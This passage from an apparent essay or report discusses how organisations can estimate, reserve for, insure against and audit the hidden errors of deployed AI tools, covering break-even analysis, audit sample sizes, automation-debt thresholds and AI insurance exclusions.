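An organisation that can't estimate its hidden errors can instead calculate how many it would take to cancel out its measured gain. American regulators use this method, called break-even analysis, when they can't measure all of a rule's effects. In its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask how large the unmeasured costs would have to be, or how small the unmeasured benefits, before a rule stopped being worthwhile.

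The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the office that reviews federal regulations, defended the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). In one of his examples, the Justice Department couldn't predict how many assaults a rule against sexual abuse in prisons would prevent, but it calculated that preventing about 1% of assaults would justify the expense. Sunstein thinks the method is most useful when analysts know at least an upper or lower limit for the missing number. For undiscovered errors, a random audit can supply that limit.

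Suppose an AI tool handles 100,000 cases a year and has a measured gain of $500,000. If each undiscovered error eventually costs someone $20,000, then 25 errors a year, or one case in 4,000 (0.025%), cancel the gain. To be 95% confident that the error rate is lower, the firm would have to audit about 12,000 cases (3 ÷ 0.00025) and find no errors. At half an hour each and $40 an hour, the audits would cost $240,000, nearly half of the gain.

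A firm that stopped after 300 audits with no errors found could rule out only error rates above 1%. It might still have 1,000 errors a year, costing $20 million.

Small audits are much better at detecting a bad deployment than at confirming that a good one is safe. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Finding just one would suggest about 333 errors a year, far more than the 25 that would cancel the gain.

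The cost of an error makes an enormous difference to how much auditing the firm needs.

| Cost of one error | Errors a year that cancel the gain | Clean audits needed to rule this out |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2,500 | 120 |
| $2,000 | 250 | 1,200 |
| $20,000 | 25 | 12,000 |

The firm can also audit fewer cases by checking only those where an expensive error is possible. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 cases could cause a $20,000 loss, the 25 errors would have to be among them, at a rate of 0.5%, and 600 clean audits would be enough. This works only if the firm can tell in advance which cases could cause such a loss.

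Only errors beyond the number staff made without AI count against the tool. If staff made 20 such errors a year, the tool could make up to 45 before the firm lost money. A firm that has never audited its human work won't know how many errors its staff made, either.

### Setting money aside

Insurers have long had to estimate the cost of harm that nobody has reported yet. A patient may discover a surgeon's mistake years after the operation, so the surgeon's insurer sets money aside every year for harm that has already happened but hasn't yet led to a claim. Actuaries estimate the amount from how long past claims took to arrive.

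A firm could do the same for its AI. Suppose it knows from experience that clients report a quarter of the losses from faulty contracts within a year. If they report $100,000 in the first year, the firm should expect $400,000 in total and set aside the other $300,000. Subtracting the full $400,000 would reduce a measured gain of $500,000 to $100,000.

This calculation gives a reserve of zero if nobody has reported a loss yet, as is usual soon after a deployment starts. Actuaries avoid this problem by starting from an expected loss, which here could be estimated from a random audit.

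No organisation seems to have published a reserve of this kind for its own AI's mistakes, and insurers have trouble setting one for their customers. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* warns that AI losses may appear as more frequent claims on types of insurance whose reserves are already under pressure. In Li's *The new liability surface of AI agents*, an actuary explains that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't always behave the same way twice.

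Past losses are also a poor guide so far. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists amounts from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. These two cases have little in common, so losses from one narrow use, such as customer-service chatbots, might be more predictable than this range suggests.

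### Automation debt

Another approach is to look for processes where errors would be hard to notice or put right. In *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), researchers at the AI lab of the bank Santander propose a warning sign for this, which they call automation debt. They calculate:

automated share = minutes in automated steps ÷ minutes in all steps

The warning goes off when the share reaches 80% and the law doesn't require a person to be involved in any step. The example is a loan application with five steps of about equal length. The bank digitises the documents, verifies the applicant's identity, fetches the credit record, assesses the risk and writes the offer.

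| | All five steps automated | A person supervises the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share | 100% | 80% |
| Does the law require a person? | No | Yes |
| Warning | Yes | No |

Each of the five decisions to automate may look safe by itself, but together they leave nobody in the process who could step in. A return on investment calculation would not show this, because it counts each automated step as a separate saving.

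The automated share does not measure how many errors there are, since a fully automated process could be nearly perfect. The exception for a legally required person is also generous, because that person may approve everything without looking. A bank that voluntarily kept a careful human check would still get the warning at 80%.

The warning belongs to a longer procedure for deciding whether to automate a job. The expected net benefit must be at least 15%, and the bank then scores the job for four risks: lost expertise, reduced ability to recover from failures, conflict with regulation and lost trust. In the researchers' examples, four jobs each have an expected benefit of 50%, but only invoice entry passes. People would stay in charge of sorting out system failures, for example, because five other automated systems depend on that job and there is no manual backup.

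Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by agreement within their lab, and they have no results yet from a comparison with past automation decisions. They admit that a firm could adjust the settings until the procedure approved the cost cuts it already wanted. They propose recording who approved each change, but this would help only if someone outside the project read the record.

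### Making the firm pay

Liability law can make a firm pay for errors that harm other people, and insurance can turn that possible future expense into a premium the firm pays now. The firm would then include the premium as a cost when calculating return on investment.

If the unchecked AI contracts cause an average loss of $80 each, an insurer that adds 25% for its own costs and profit would charge $100 a contract to cover the whole loss. The firm would rather pay $30 for a human check than $100 for insurance if the law made it liable for that loss.

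With the firm's share still at a quarter, the premium would be only $25, and the firm would still skip the check. Insurance therefore prices only the harm for which somebody is legally responsible.

The insurer also has to know whether the firm really checks. If the insurer charged $100 for every contract either way, the firm would save $30 by skipping the check and leave the insurer to pay for the mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard.

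Current law leaves much of the harm out of the price. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The firm that uses the model must absorb any larger loss or pass it on. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although the European Union has extended its product liability rules to software and AI. Catalini and colleagues recommend stronger liability for rare, very large losses, so that careful firms don't lose out to reckless ones.

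### AI exclusions and AI cover

Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered many AI mistakes because the policies didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that this worries insurers because a single mistake can lead to thousands of claims. For example, a badly adjusted AI inspection system on a production line can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

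Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest version excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it.

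Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filings of AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. A later article by the same journalist, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), cites the second figure, but it counts filings, not policies, and nobody knows how many customers have the exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard wording, told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were using it. AIG, a large insurer, has obtained permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so, according to CSIS.

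Other insurers are selling AI cover explicitly. CSIS describes a Munich Re policy that pays out when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, so both sides have to measure the model's errors. The start-up AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to have independent auditors try to make a customer's AI agents fail or leak data, and to charge less for safer systems. In September 2026 CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*), and in November Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI into their policies, while American insurers are focusing on excluding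 it.

It is hard to know how much of this cover would pay out. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They relied mostly on insurers' public statements and warn that the contracts may cover less. They think the most novel problem is that thousands of firms use the same few models, so one fault could hit many of an insurer's customers at once.

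Insurance exclusions for AI could reduce hidden harm or make it worse. A firm that knows it has no cover for AI mistakes has a stronger reason to check for them. But a small firm may not have read the new clause, and if a large claim bankrupts it, the victims go unpaid. CSIS worries more that exclusions will slow AI adoption, which is harmful only where the adoption would have been worthwhile.

Insurers have a mixed record as safety inspectors. CSIS gives them much of the credit for fire codes and crash testing. It also describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, set shallow security requirements and often reimbursed ransoms. These insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems, and AI insurers have the same difficulty.

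Some of the most prominent warnings about unpriced AI risk also come from people who sell insurance against it. A July 2026 report by AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was unpriced. AIUC gains if the market for specialist cover grows, as Insurance Business notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

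### Can invented numbers mislead?

Several of the calculations above need a price for an error, and the $20,000 figure is invented. The best-known case against such prices is *Priceless* (2004), a critique by the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling of how economists analyse health and environmental rules. They argued that putting a dollar value on lives and health hides moral choices behind apparent precision. They criticised, for example, the calculation that smoking saves governments money because smokers die before they collect much of their pensions.

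This objection is strongest when the harm isn't financial. A wrong renewal date eventually leads to a bill, but there is no sensible way to put a price on the distress of someone wrongly accused of owing the government money. Robodebt would have been unlawful even if it had made a profit. For harms like these, an organisation can report the number of errors beside the financial gain, without pricing them. A minister could then decide whether saving $500,000 was worth sending false debts to up to 25 people.

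Ackerman and Heinzerling also complained that analysts tend to ignore whatever they can't price. A firm that refuses to estimate its hidden errors does the same, because the standard formula then counts them as zero. It is better to try a wide range of prices than to choose one or none. If the gain remains at both $200 and $20,000 an error, the exact price doesn't matter. If it remains only at the low end, the reported return depends on a guess.

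A precise-looking estimate can do harm by leading people to stop looking for errors. Someone who hears that 300 audits found none may reasonably assume the system is safe, even though that result is consistent with 1,000 errors a year. Reporting the highest plausible number of errors instead of "no errors found" would avoid this.

People can also game any of these measures once their budgets depend on the results. A department can choose easy cases for the audit or define an error narrowly. Two reviewers who compare notes will have more errors in common, which makes the batch look cleaner. If one finds 40 errors and all of the other's 30 are among them, the formula gives an estimate of zero unfound errors. Even the automated share is easy to adjust. If a process has four automated steps and one manual step, each taking ten minutes, the share is 80%, but if the manual step takes 11 minutes,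 the share drops to 78% and the warning disappears.

Most of this gaming is harder if people with no stake in the project draw the sample and check it, as the secret inspectors did in the Chinese factories. Paying auditors the same whether or not they find errors also helps. A manager whose bonus depends on a low error count can lower the count most easily by having fewer cases checked.
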